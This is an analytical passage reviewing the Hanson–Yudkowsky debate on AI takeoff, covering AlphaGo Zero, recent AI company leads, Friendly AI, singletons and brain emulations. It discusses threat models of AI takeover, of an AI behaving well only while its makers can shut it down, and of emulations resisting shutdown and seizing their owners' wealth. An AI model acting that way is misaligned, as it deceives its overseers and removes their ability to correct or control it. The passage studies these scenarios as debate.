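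Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. Our brains are only about three times as large as we would expect in a primate of our size, yet people can build things that chimpanzees can't understand. Natural selection produced this advantage without any insight. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalled that Hanson saw the advantage as a one-time gain, because it allowed people to accumulate culture.

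The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one step can matter enormously, but a foom needs a long series of steps. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of better design from those of greater size. Hanson accepted in 2008 that evolution's clumsiness left substantial improvements to find, but he saw no reason to think anyone could find them quickly. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he would be influenced by evidence of important design differences between human and other primate brains, or by examples of single innovations that made a system much better.

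In February 2010 Hanson compared minds with cities. Land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people had organised the city, and nobody fully understands why it works. Someone with a complete theory of cities could in principle design a far better one and make trillions. Hanson argued that we don't worry about this because a city works well when people get thousands of details right, and that a mind is similar. But a new program is much easier to try out than a new city. Developers can change a copy of a program, test it and delete it if it fails, so they may be able to improve a mind faster than planners can improve New York.

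### "Architecture" and "content" in two senses

Hanson defined a system's content as its small modular features and its architecture as its most important, least modular features. Architecture is therefore important by definition, but he disputed how much a system gains from a better architecture and how often anyone finds one.

Yudkowsky and Hanson used "architecture" differently. On 11 December, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, which is mostly about deep insights. He counted the kind of knowledge that leads a mind to look for causes in its surroundings as architecture, whereas Hanson had already counted something very similar as content. When Yudkowsky asked whether a baby gets raw data fed into the right architecture, Hanson replied that a baby also inherits a great deal of information about which patterns to expect. He explained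 that by "info" he meant anything within an architecture "that helps you focus attention well", rather than facts about Paris.

So the dispute may have been partly over words. Hanson said that minds need a lot of content and Yudkowsky said that they mostly need architecture, but "content" and "architecture" may both have included some of the same inherited expectations.

Following Chalmers, we can stop using both words and ask whether a small team could give a mind what it needs. Yudkowsky thought it could, with a few programmer-teachers at first and later "a huge pool of e-data". Hanson thought the team would have to inherit much of what humanity has already worked out, and that groups that shared would do this better than a team working alone. They still disagreed, but less than their slogans suggested, because most of the electronic data Yudkowsky had in mind would also come from other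 people.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned partly from human games and had beaten one of the world's best players in a famous match. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and reached a superhuman level after three days. Meyer (2017) reported in *Google’s New AlphaGo Breakthrough Could Take Algorithms Where No Humans Have Gone* that it beat the version that had won that match by 100 games to nil. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version had used 48.

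AlphaGo Zero was also simpler, with a single neural network that learned from its own games which moves tend to win. The earlier AlphaGo had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it tested moves by playing out random games to the end.

Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. The program became stronger after DeepMind discarded the Go tactics that people had spent centuries developing and teaching to children. As he understood Hanson's view, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. DeepMind also hadn't needed parts from a large market of specialised suppliers. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without improving themselves in the sense he meant in 2008. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed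 of its progress.

Go is a closed system, so a program can produce all the experience it needs by playing itself. Yudkowsky anticipated that Hanson might now reply that the real world contains vital facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly. If so, he said, people should write down this assumption and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers had long had simple, general tools that do particular jobs better than people, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as a valuable new one. But he argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, in which the many details matter more than the architecture. One more simple tool was therefore little evidence about how complex a broad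 system would have to be.

A reader objected that Hanson was treating the result as no evidence at all. Hanson replied that he was treating it as the difference between having some number of simple tools and having one more. Another reader said that a long run of systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would support Yudkowsky's view. Someone, apparently Hanson, called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant kind of evidence.

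In Go, the result counts against Hanson's emphasis on content. Opening moves and local tactics are content on either man's definition, because they are small, separable pieces of knowledge, and the program did better without the human versions of them. The result is much weaker evidence about biology or business, where a program can't generate endless perfect practice from a page of rules. It also gives only partial support for locality. Yudkowsky noted that if rivals could not build the same program, the reason was Google's chips or DeepMind's skill at using existing ideas. Chips can keep a company ahead, but DeepMind had taken some of those ideas from published work open to everyone.

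The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post that much of the argument also fits OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both used the transformer, a simple and widely available design, with a great deal of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs. These models are closer to the long run of evidence the reader had asked for, because a language model can do many different tasks.

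Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Language models got surprisingly far that way, which counts against his prediction. But their data was human writing, so they also inherited human knowledge on a vast scale, as he said an AI must. It helps a lone project that it can collect this writing without buying anything from other AI developers, but the project is also easier to copy because rivals can collect much of the same writing and use the same design.

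### Leads between AI companies since 2023

Leads in AI have recently been short. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks.

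These figures count models rather than companies, so they make the competition look closer than it was. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, lists the record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The first five were o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Google DeepMind made Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI made the rest, so two of the four changes in the lead replaced one OpenAI model with another. OpenAI's first lead in this series lasted six and a half months, from 12 September 2024 to 31 March 2025.

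Reasoning models are also a test of what happens after a large insight. Since they appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. That supports Yudkowsky's view that one idea can make a big difference. But a rival used OpenAI's idea to take the lead about half a year later, which is the kind of leak Hanson expected.

Companies further behind have also kept up. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that the best Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. It also compared closed models with open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers so that anyone can run or adapt the model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would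 take almost seven months to close, so either recent progress has been faster or the two averages don't match exactly.

Open-weight models also come close to the ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky said in 2008 nobody could buy. A developer can download one and train it further for a new purpose. But this is easiest when the developer keeps the model's whole design, and it is much harder to move a single concept from one model to another, so part of the barrier he described remains.

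The top places are close as well. In September, two Claude models from Anthropic led a test of office work by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. But Astra needed less text to reach its answers than almost any other model near the top.

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool planned to keep its main improvements to itself. The leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models secret, but they sell access to many of the same models that their own engineers use for research. The four-month lag of open-weight models roughly indicates how long secrecy protects a lead, though money and chips must explain some of the lag. A company could have a bigger lead than public rankings show, because a much stronger model used only for its own research would not appear in them.

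### What short leads can show about a threshold

Yudkowsky expected one project to gain a decisive lead after its AI became good enough at improving itself, but he did not claim that it would be far ahead at every stage. In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average and grows if each releases 1.0006. The two reactions would be hard to tell apart over a few generations, but after 10,000 generations the first would have about 1/400 as many neutrons as it started with, and the second about 400 times as many.

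Short leads before such a threshold are therefore weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than they first appear. Suppose short leads were 90% likely if Hanson is right and 60% likely if Yudkowsky is. Someone who began with even odds should then favour Hanson by 3 to 2, a small shift.

Some of Yudkowsky's reasons can be tested earlier. In November 2008 he wrote that the gaps between AI projects would probably be larger than those between nanotechnology projects, because insights would play a larger role. He also based much of his case for locality on the great variety of AI designs, which he said would remain a barrier unless it changed drastically. It has changed a good deal, since many leading developers now build on similar designs and copy one another's methods within months. That weakens his argument that one project would start the takeoff alone, but it doesn't show that a project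 already past the threshold would share its gains.

He also said that if programmers gradually pushed an AI up to average human ability and it still couldn't improve itself, that would be "a hit against me to some degree". He said his analysis would be wrong if they continued past the smartest humans and there was still no intelligence explosion. The steady rise of 14 points a year looks a little like the start of this path, but the index doesn't measure how close a model is to doing AI research by itself.

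Growth may also change how much a short lead matters. Hanson wrote in "Stuck In Throat" that the main difficulty with Yudkowsky's foom was that it would happen much faster than rival teams could react. The table shows how much more capable the leader would be than a rival following the same path seven weeks or four months behind.

| Time for capability to double | Seven weeks ahead | Four months ahead |
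|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% more | 26% more |
| One month | 3 times | 16 times |
| One week | 128 times | about 170,000 times |

The last two rows use the doubling times that Hanson forecast for the whole world economy. At those speeds, a lead that now makes little difference could be decisive, even without a foom. So for gains to be shared as he expected, rivals would have to copy advances much faster as growth speeds up. They might do so if AIs also do the copying. Leads have become shorter since GPT-4, which favors his view, but rivals would have to catch up within days to stay close to a leader that doubled its capability every week.

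## What "Friendly" and "total war" meant to each man

If one project might gain a decisive lead, its AI's goals matter, and so does how everyone else would treat the project. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about both in November and December 2008. They cleared up a misunderstanding over "unfriendly" in three comments. Another, over "total war", lasted more than two weeks and became a moral charge against Yudkowsky's whole project.

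### Two meanings of "unfriendly"

When Hanson first posted his list of competitive factors on 16 November, he called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor "severely dominate all others". Yudkowsky objected that his own use of the word referred to an AI's final goals and behaviour. In his sense, a mind could be far more powerful than everyone else and still be Friendly, as long as it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. He asked whether Hanson had really thought "Friendly AI" meant anything else, since that would suggest Hanson knew very little about his position.

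Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence to say that the prospect of one competitor dominating the rest is a reason to worry about whether that competitor is friendly. Yudkowsky accepted the change at once. Hanson kept to this usage, and two weeks later he described a friendly AI as one whose wishes its makers really know and have chosen as carefully as possible, which is close to Yudkowsky's meaning.

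Hanson still wasn't sure whose friendliness worried Yudkowsky most. On 5 December, in "Friendly Projects vs. Products", he asked whether the main danger was that the winning developers would mistreat the losers, or that the AI would rebel against its developers. He thought rival developers could reduce the first danger by buying shares in one another. His example was the board game Imperial, where the players are bankers, and one whose country is threatened can either fight or buy control of the country threatening it.

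Yudkowsky answered "without the tiniest trace of hesitation" that his main concern was the AI. That settled what the word meant, but the two still disagreed about whether caution would be enough to keep an AI under control. Hanson thought an AI would get out of control mainly because a few project leaders were overconfident. If every project took the problem seriously, he thought, they would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow down when necessary. Yudkowsky thought good intentions and caution would fail without new mathematics, which he admitted he did not have. An AI might rewrite itself a billion times, and its goals would have to survive every change. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, they would survive all billion rewrites only 37% of the time. If the chance were one in a million, they would almost certainly be lost.

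Yudkowsky also thought testing could not solve the problem, because a test predicts behaviour only in similar conditions. An AI that behaves well while its programmers can switch it off may behave differently once they can't. Hanson asked why tests on an AI near human level would reveal nothing useful about its later values, and MIRI printed no answer. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had given a reason to distrust the tests but not to think them worthless.

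### Hanson's warning about total war

On 27 November, Yudkowsky imagined a state that develops emulated researchers one day before its rivals. He wrote that the state could publish its methods, but would have to trust that no partner was holding back a better one. Carl Shulman added that a state with such a lead could disarm the world's dictatorships, and that an obedient population of emulations could be used to impose a single global order.

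Hanson replied two days later in "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that people can describe any new technology as a conflict and any conflict as a total war. In a total war, as he used the term, each side believes that the other will accept only complete victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that every gain for one is a loss for the other. Each side therefore refuses to cooperate with its enemy and tolerates little dissent or luxury at home.

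Hanson thought that believing in a total war could bring one about. In his words, "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Suppose two laboratories would both rather share their results than race, but neither wants to share with a rival that is holding back. Each will then do whatever it expects the other to do, so a rumour of a race can start one. Hanson therefore asked people not to discuss the possibility carelessly, and noted that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races they believed they had to win.

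Hanson accepted that one group might win a great deal. If computers were the last thing brain emulation needed, emulated workers would replace human ones gradually as computers got cheaper. But if computers were already cheap and one group suddenly made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells, it could become enormously rich. He argued that a big prize does not by itself produce a war. Most other technologies had not led to war, so anyone who expected this one to do so needed to explain what made it different.

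Yudkowsky said he would never have used a phrase as combative as "total tech war", and defied Hanson to find one like it in his writing. His own term was "winner take all". He then gave a useful answer to the argument about self-fulfilling beliefs, by separating three ways a technology might develop:

| How progress comes | If competitors share their advances | If they don't share |
|---|---|---|
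| Smoothly | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steeply | The leader stays only slightly ahead | One competitor pulls away and dominates |
| In sudden jumps, or in forms that are hard to share | One competitor may still get the chance to take over | One competitor may get the chance to take over |

The result depends on what competitors expect of one another only in the middle row. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology there and AI in the bottom row, so he did not think talking about a takeover made one more likely. The table answers Hanson's general argument, but it doesn't show which row AI belongs in. Hanson pointed this out and asked for "a damn good additional argument" that AI would be more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

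### Why Yudkowsky wanted a singleton

Hanson also wrote that if everything is at stake, "winner take all" and "total war" are the same thing, because it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or lets you starve. Yudkowsky replied on 30 November in "Singletons Rule OK". He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group or machine the option of becoming a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Yudkowsky argued that having this option is a fact about the technology and implies nothing about what its owner will do. Hanson had accepted this distinction between power and values two weeks earlier.

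Yudkowsky thought that if sharing its technology and trading were worth 10 to an AI with no concern for people, and taking over the universe were worth 1,000, the AI would take over and use the atoms in our bodies along with everything else. But he thought other minds were possible that would not kill people, starve them or meddle in their lives. A singleton could also be something other than an AI, such as a world government with its own army, or a computer system running the galaxy that could be changed only by an 80% vote of the population.

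For Yudkowsky, the future without a singleton was the "obviously abhorrent" one. If many powers can attack one another, each has to spend much of what it owns on defence. He also feared a race to colonise space won by those who burn through resources fastest, an outcome he took from two of Hanson's papers. He thought someone must also be able to enforce the most important rules. He imagined a serial killer's digital descendant who owns a computer powered by a star, with a septillion captive minds inside it and defences against anyone who tries to rescue them. Preventing this everywhere requires some rule that nobody in the whole future can escape.

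That argument supports having a few universal rules more than it supports having a single ruler. Yudkowsky allowed for this, writing that a good outcome needed "if not a singleton" then at least some stable global properties. If AIs improved slowly, he would want emulated people to set up a constitution under majority control. Hanson agreed that we might want a singleton if we could choose which sort, but he worried about the war that people might have to fight to create one. So their views of a good outcome were closer than Yudkowsky had supposed when he wrote that their feelings seemed to be "180 degrees opposed".

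James Miller suggested in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky were also talking about different periods. Hanson was denying that one group would dominate soon after the first emulations, while Yudkowsky was describing the time around an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if those periods were many years apart. This would reconcile their forecasts about emulations, but not their estimates of the chance that a hand-coded AI would take over first.

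### Whether the project was a declaration of war

Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if one machine could make a sudden, large jump in ability. Yudkowsky called such a plan a "line of retreat", because people find it easier to consider an unwelcome idea once they know how they would live with it. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win, or failing that, to help the people who most shared his values win.

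Yudkowsky found this a poor line of retreat, because he had asked about a jump in ability and Hanson had answered about a war. He argued that someone who came to believe in such jumps would first look for a way to avoid the war, perhaps by slowing down AI in favour of improving human minds. Hanson apologised if his language had offended, but did not withdraw the charge. He said that telling the world you are building an AI and plan for it to take over "sounds to me like a declaration of total war". He added that if he shared Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join his coalition.

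Yudkowsky then compared the charge with Hanson's definition. He did not think all his dealings with the world were zero-sum, and he cooperated with it whenever he shopped at a supermarket. He was happy to have dissent and luxury on his own side. He also wrote that "you should at least stab someone in the throat" at some point in a total war.

Yudkowsky was right that these attitudes were not his. But he had left out the most relevant part of Hanson's definition, that a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. By that definition, other people could put Yudkowsky in a total war without his wanting one. Hanson had made it easier to confuse being in a war with wanting one, because he spoke of declaring war, which implies intent.

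Hanson replied that he wasn't interested in which English words fit best, and compared the project to a person about to step on an ant. The person may barely be trying, but an ant that understood would see total war. If the person has underestimated what the ant can do, he will regret showing his intention. So if an AI cannot easily take over, a project that announces it will take over could cause a serious conflict and gain nothing from it.

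Most of this dispute depends on the phrase "total war". Yudkowsky was denying that he was hostile, while Hanson was predicting that other people would feel threatened, and both can be true. By 7 December, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson had put his claim more carefully, writing that most people who thought such a plan could succeed would see it as an act of war, however benevolent its creator said the AI would be. If so, the more people Yudkowsky convinced that the plan could work, the more would feel threatened by it. But Hanson also noted that if most of the world came to agree with Yudkowsky, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

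Hanson accepted much of the moral reasoning behind the plan. In "Stuck In Throat", also posted on 30 November, he ended his summary of Yudkowsky's view with its practical conclusion, that if an AI could suddenly become too powerful to control, and nobody could stop every other project from trying, the only reasonable strategy was to be first with a friendly one. He wrote that he did not disagree with this paragraph, but he had trouble accepting the ones before it. He wondered whether an AI's makers could slow it down near human level to learn its goals, or whether fast emulations could monitor it. A week later he repeated that if Yudkowsky were sure, "he should push ahead anyway".

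### "A God to rule us all"

On 8 December Yudkowsky listed two of Hanson's phrases, "total war" and "a God to rule us all", as likely sources of their disagreement. The second was Hanson's description of a finished Friendly AI, and he used it the next day in "Two Visions Of Heritage", where he compared their pictures of history.

In Hanson's view, we inherit a huge stock of innovations from cells, minds, hunting, farming and industry. Competition produced these innovations, mostly in small pieces, and they include beliefs and values as well as techniques. People rely less on an older layer of innovations when a faster-growing one becomes available, as they did when they gave up hunting for farming. He expected people to do this again by becoming emulations, and their values to keep changing as a result.

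Hanson took Yudkowsky to be imagining a team of geniuses who design a small AI that suddenly takes over the world. The AI would reinvent everything from raw data, so it could erase the rest of our inheritance more thoroughly than the biblical flood. From then on, it would act on whatever its makers had told it to love. If they were wise, they would probably have told it to love them, their descendants, their associates and their values. If they were unwise, the universe would become "a vast random horror".

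Yudkowsky answered that he didn't think this represented his views "even poorly". Instead of listing the errors there, he asked what Hanson's future would contain that we would consider good if values kept changing until hardly anyone shared ours. If the answer was nothing, he wrote, people should take almost any risk to prevent it. Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of changed values, he suggested that emulations might be only mildly upset by death when many recent copies of them were still alive, a change that didn't seem terrible to him. The example shows that some changes would be harmless, but Yudkowsky had asked what would keep the harmful ones from happening.

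Hanson promised to correct any errors that Yudkowsky pointed out. The version MIRI printed still has the makers telling their God to love them.

### The list of positions

Two days later, in *What I Think If Not Why*, Yudkowsky listed his beliefs without trying to justify them, which he said went "tremendously against my grain". He confirmed more of Hanson's portrait than his first reaction had suggested. He expected an AI to grow very quickly once it could improve itself, and he thought a good outcome would take deep insight from its makers. He also expected its values to freeze forever, whether good or bad. He thought they would be bad by default, because researchers with shallow insights would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly, let its goals drift, and then became clever enough to lock them in.

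Hanson's serious error concerned where a Friendly AI's values would come from. Yudkowsky wrote that its programmers must not give it their own, whether those were libertarian, socialist or simply a wish to make people happy. He called this the first, middle and last thing he said on the subject. His alternative was coherent extrapolated volition, which he had described in a 2004 document. It would work roughly like this:

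1. The programmers build an AI whose task is to work out what humanity would want, without a list of good things to produce.
2. The AI works out the values people could reach if they thought theirs through until their principles and judgements no longer conflicted. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette but decide on reflection that she would rather not want it.
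3. The AI lays the possible results for the whole human species over one another and looks for what has the most coherent support.
4. It writes a new program on that basis, and the new program replaces it.

Yudkowsky hoped the result would be an AI that set up better rules for the world, faded into the background and vanished when nobody needed it any more. But he thought he had no right to program that outcome into it. He had also offered the procedure as a way to avoid conflict, writing on 29 November that altruistic projects would cooperate more easily on something this general than if one wanted libertarianism and another social democracy.

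Hanson acknowledged the correction but kept his objection. He wrote that a man can love Suzy, or kind and funny women, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects, and each of these is still his own love. Likewise, an AI that carried out the result of a fair procedure would be acting on Yudkowsky's love of that procedure. That love might well be superior, but many people would still see the attempt to put them under its control as an act of war.

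Yudkowsky replied that someone who cuts a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all, even though cutting it equally shows that he values fairness. Otherwise, he argued, we would have to call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. He was right that a fair procedure differs from a selfish one, but people sharing a pie can see that the shares are equal, while people affected by the AI would have to trust a small team's account of an untried procedure. Some would object even if they trusted it. A dictator who expects to lose power under a fair division, for example, has more reason to fight the plan if he believes it will work.

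Readers discussed similar doubts under the post. One thought Yudkowsky had designed the procedure to meet Hanson's objection, since an AI that found enough people strongly opposed to it would presumably shut itself down. That protects people only if the AI works, and they fear partly that it won't. Another asked what the team would do if a member threatened to go public unless the others changed the procedure. A third, apparently Phil Goetz, understood that programmers were not supposed to insert their own values, but thought their philosophies would be very hard to escape. He preferred to let groups with different values compete, which is close to the first of Hanson's two visions.

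### The ring of power

Yudkowsky took up the argument again on 15 December in "Not Taking Over the World". He asked Hanson what he would do, "so as to *not* take over the world", if someone gave him unlimited power that he could use with perfect precision.

Yudkowsky argued that doing nothing with unlimited power is also a choice, since someone who could cure every disease and does not has left the sick as they are. He conceded that murderers would still be responsible for their murders, that a person who held back for fear of destroying the world would have done the right thing, and that it would stretch ordinary language to say such a person had taken over the world. But someone with unlimited power could no longer say that he had wanted to help and couldn't, or that he had to restrain other people to protect himself.

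Hanson answered by imagining a dozen people standing around a magic ring that makes its owner invincible. If they could not make a deal and someone was about to grab the ring, he would grab it first, provided he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and ask for advice.

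The story includes both points that still stood after the month's corrections. Hanson grants Yudkowsky's point that doing nothing leaves the ring to someone else, but he still expects the others to fight anyone who reaches for it. Neither point refutes the other. Which matters more depends on whether there is a ring and whether the dozen people can make a deal. The two men already disagreed on both questions, the first about locality and the second about trust.

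Yudkowsky pointed out that his question assumed Hanson already had the ring. Hanson then said that he had never meant to express dissatisfaction with Yudkowsky's plans for it, and that he approved of his working on them. His only objection was that if too many people overestimated the chance of such a scenario, they would neglect more important ones, as he thought they did with global warming. This objection was much milder than the charge of total war, and is hard to reconcile with some of what he had written earlier. It reduced the moral dispute to how likely the scenario was and how much attention it deserved.

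Yudkowsky tried once more, asking what Hanson would advise if his fellow economist Tyler Cowen had the ring. Hanson advised "no sudden moves". He wrote that he could not say what he would conclude after careful thought, because if he could, he wouldn't need to do the thinking. He asked whether there was some way to put off the problem until it arose, since answering now would take a lot of effort for a problem that seemed unlikely.

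MIRI printed no reply, but coherent extrapolated volition itself puts off most of the problem. The AI is supposed to work out what a good future contains from what people would want after careful thought, so its designers don't have to decide that themselves. They still need to get the procedure right before the AI becomes powerful, and on Yudkowsky's account they could not correct it afterwards.

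## Yudkowsky's picture of Hanson's machine economy

Hanson doubted that anyone would get the chance to seize overwhelming power. He expected the first machines with human abilities to be copies of human brains, which many competing companies would build and hire out. To make such a whole-brain emulation, or em, engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a model of its cells on a computer. If the model were accurate enough, it would think and talk like the person scanned. On 8 December 2008 Yudkowsky briefly summarized Hanson's view of this future and got some of it wrong.

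### Why Hanson expected emulations first

In his main post on ems, "Emulations Go Foom" (22 November), Hanson called them the AI scenario he understood best. He did not argue that they would come first, and said in a comment that other posts would have to compare the chances of different routes.

Hanson gave his reasons elsewhere. He thought a mind needs a huge stock of content, which an em would inherit without anyone having to understand it. In "Two Visions Of Heritage" he suggested that people might become ems first and later make other AIs by moving the content of minds into new designs. His years in AI research also led him to expect that better ways to organise a mind would be very hard to find.

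A blog post about a later interview with Hanson, *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), agreed that emulation was the most plausible route, because nature has already done so much to optimise the brain, but added that it might take much more than 50 years. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Hanson thought efforts to model the brain could succeed within 25 to 50 years.

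### "Emulations Go Foom"

Hanson began with investors' incentives. An em that costs more to run than any human worker earns would be of little direct use, but the sole right to make one that costs less to run than most workers earn would be worth many trillions of dollars. He thought dozens of groups would try to build one once a billion dollars bought a 1% chance of success. Even if the prize were only $1 trillion, that chance would be worth $10 billion on average.

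Most projects would fail within a decade and show the others what not to try. Eventually one would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rivals to copy the method and doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then try to make its em cheaper by leaving out details of the brain that proved unnecessary. Hanson expected this to cut costs by several orders of magnitude before further savings became hard to find. The first team to make an em might not be the first to sell one, and regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product.

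Hanson still expected very unequal gains. The winners might earn enough to make Bill Gates look like a tribal chief proud of his extra feathers, and one nation might dominate the world as Britain once did. But he did not see how anyone could take over without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

Once ems were cheap, companies could make as many as they needed. They would assign faster ems to urgent work, such as improving ems and computer chips, and might build whole cities for groups of them. The economy would settle into a faster growth rate, though it might reach a still faster one within a few years. Most ems would be poor, because companies would keep copying them until wages fell close to the cost of running an em. In a passage he added from his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson wrote that their poverty did not depend much on whether they were slaves, illegal workers or free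 tenants who faced eviction.

Yudkowsky objected to the cost savings because he thought that anyone who could make an em a thousand times cheaper to run, without driving it insane, would know enough to make it smarter too. Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings from a first em that would probably copy far more detail than necessary. That is a fair answer, since engineers can discover by trial that a detail doesn't matter without knowing how to improve the rest. Yudkowsky also remarked that a slow enough foom is "indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed, and took this to mean that people might not need to worry about friendliness in most fooms.

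### Shulman's replies

Carl Shulman argued the same day, in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", that ems could themselves cause a sudden, enormous rise in ability. He let *s* be the number of researcher-years spent on improving ems, *h* the project's computing hardware, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Better designs raise *e*, so the same hardware runs more researchers, who improve the designs further. More hardware speeds this up. Shulman thought a government could give a project much of its country's computing capacity, enough for many millions of ems. If a set of improvements would take a few thousand human engineers ten years, it would take a workforce a thousand times larger less than four days.

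Shulman wrote that a tenfold increase in hardware could turn steady growth into an immediate explosion. In his equation, the increase would make every doubling ten times faster, but whether each doubling is shorter than the last depends on how fast *e* rises with *s*. The equation also assumes that a thousand times as many researchers get a thousand times as much done. Yudkowsky himself denied this sixteen days later, writing that 10,000 researchers cannot do in one year what 100 researchers do in 100 years. Ems could avoid part of this problem by running faster, as Shulman had suggested.

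Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion" because it ignored opportunity cost, meaning what a company gives up by using something itself. If an em costs $10,000 a year to run and rents for $100,000, a company that keeps it for its own research gives up $100,000 in rent. A rival pays $100,000 to hire one, so the research costs both the same. Yudkowsky still thought the company had an advantage because it got its ems "wholesale instead of retail".

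Hanson's accounting is correct once anyone can hire an em. Shulman, though, was describing an earlier period, when one project knows how to make cheap ems and keeps the method secret. James Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. But until the rival had its own ems, that money would mostly buy human researchers. So the dispute depended on how long the secret would last. Hanson expected a lead of about a year at most, which could be long enough if millions of ems were doing the research.

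In his second post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" (23 November), Shulman asked what would become of the ems. A company would train one em in a new skill, then replace untrained ems with copies of it. He imagined millions of copies of a woman called Alice working for Google as programmers in one language. When a new language arrives, copies of Bob do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and know that Google will soon shut them down.

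Shulman thought that if the Alices resist, they can find allies among the other ems who expect the same fate, and together they may seize the wealth of the humans who own the hardware. If they don't resist, he thought, someone must have found a very effective way to control ems, and a government could use the same control to take over the world.

Hanson replied the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He wrote that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, mostly without totalitarian rule. Companies might offer obsolete ems a retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. They could introduce replacements gradually, or keep copies that would become obsolete at the same time off neighbouring hardware. Other copies of the same em could own the hardware and switch it off themselves.

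Shulman agreed that such methods might work, and said their power was his point. But some of them work by making it hard for ems to act together, which a government planning a takeover would need them to do. Others could serve either purpose, such as Hanson's proposal to train only ems who had never rebelled, even in simulations. Shulman asked how likely a government project with a six-month lead would be to take over using these methods. Hanson answered that repossessing hardware and checking work histories were nowhere near enough, and asked for the model behind the fear. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it.

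### The "black box" portrait

In "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky described the machines in Hanson's future as "little black boxes" that resembled humans but were more numerous and cheaper to build, teach and run. They were no faster, "let alone smarter". In this picture, labour became cheaper at a pace set by Moore's law and the economy grew much faster, but the world otherwise looked like ours. Yudkowsky added that Hanson seemed to model AIs no differently from ems.

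Hanson corrected three points in the comments:

| Yudkowsky's description | Hanson's correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ems are no faster than people | He had written about communities of faster ems | The sentence is still in the ebook |
| Outside forces set the pace of Moore's law | He had modelled it as learning by doing, where costs fall as producers gain experience | MIRI printed no direct reply |
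| The economy doubles every six months | He had guessed a week to a month | Yudkowsky promised to change the text, and the ebook says "every month" |

The mistake about speed is the hardest to excuse, because Hanson had written about sped-up ems on 22 November, and Yudkowsky had called them "smarter, much faster, and far more numerous" than biological humans in a comment replying that day. He may have been thinking mainly of Hanson's paper on machine intelligence, since he said he had taken the doubling time from it.

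Hanson's correction about Moore's law is only partly right, because the main versions of his model left out learning by doing.

These corrections did not resolve Yudkowsky's main complaint. He wanted to open the black box and ask what happens when someone enlarges a mind, speeds it up or changes its design. He thought each change would have different effects from adding more minds. For example, a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person.

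### Hanson's defence of simple models

Hanson answered on 9 December in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, named after the rational, self-interested person of economic theory. He found the complaint odd, since people usually accuse economists of leaving out too much human detail. Physicists treat objects as points and surfaces as frictionless unless they have a reason not to. Economists similarly assume that people are identical and selfish, live forever and make no mistakes, and they add realism where it matters. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists "can't usually tell" whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans.

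He then suggested ways to describe AIs better. Like ems, they could copy themselves, keep backups and run at different speeds. They might also trade parts of their minds, or let others inspect those parts to prove they would keep a promise.

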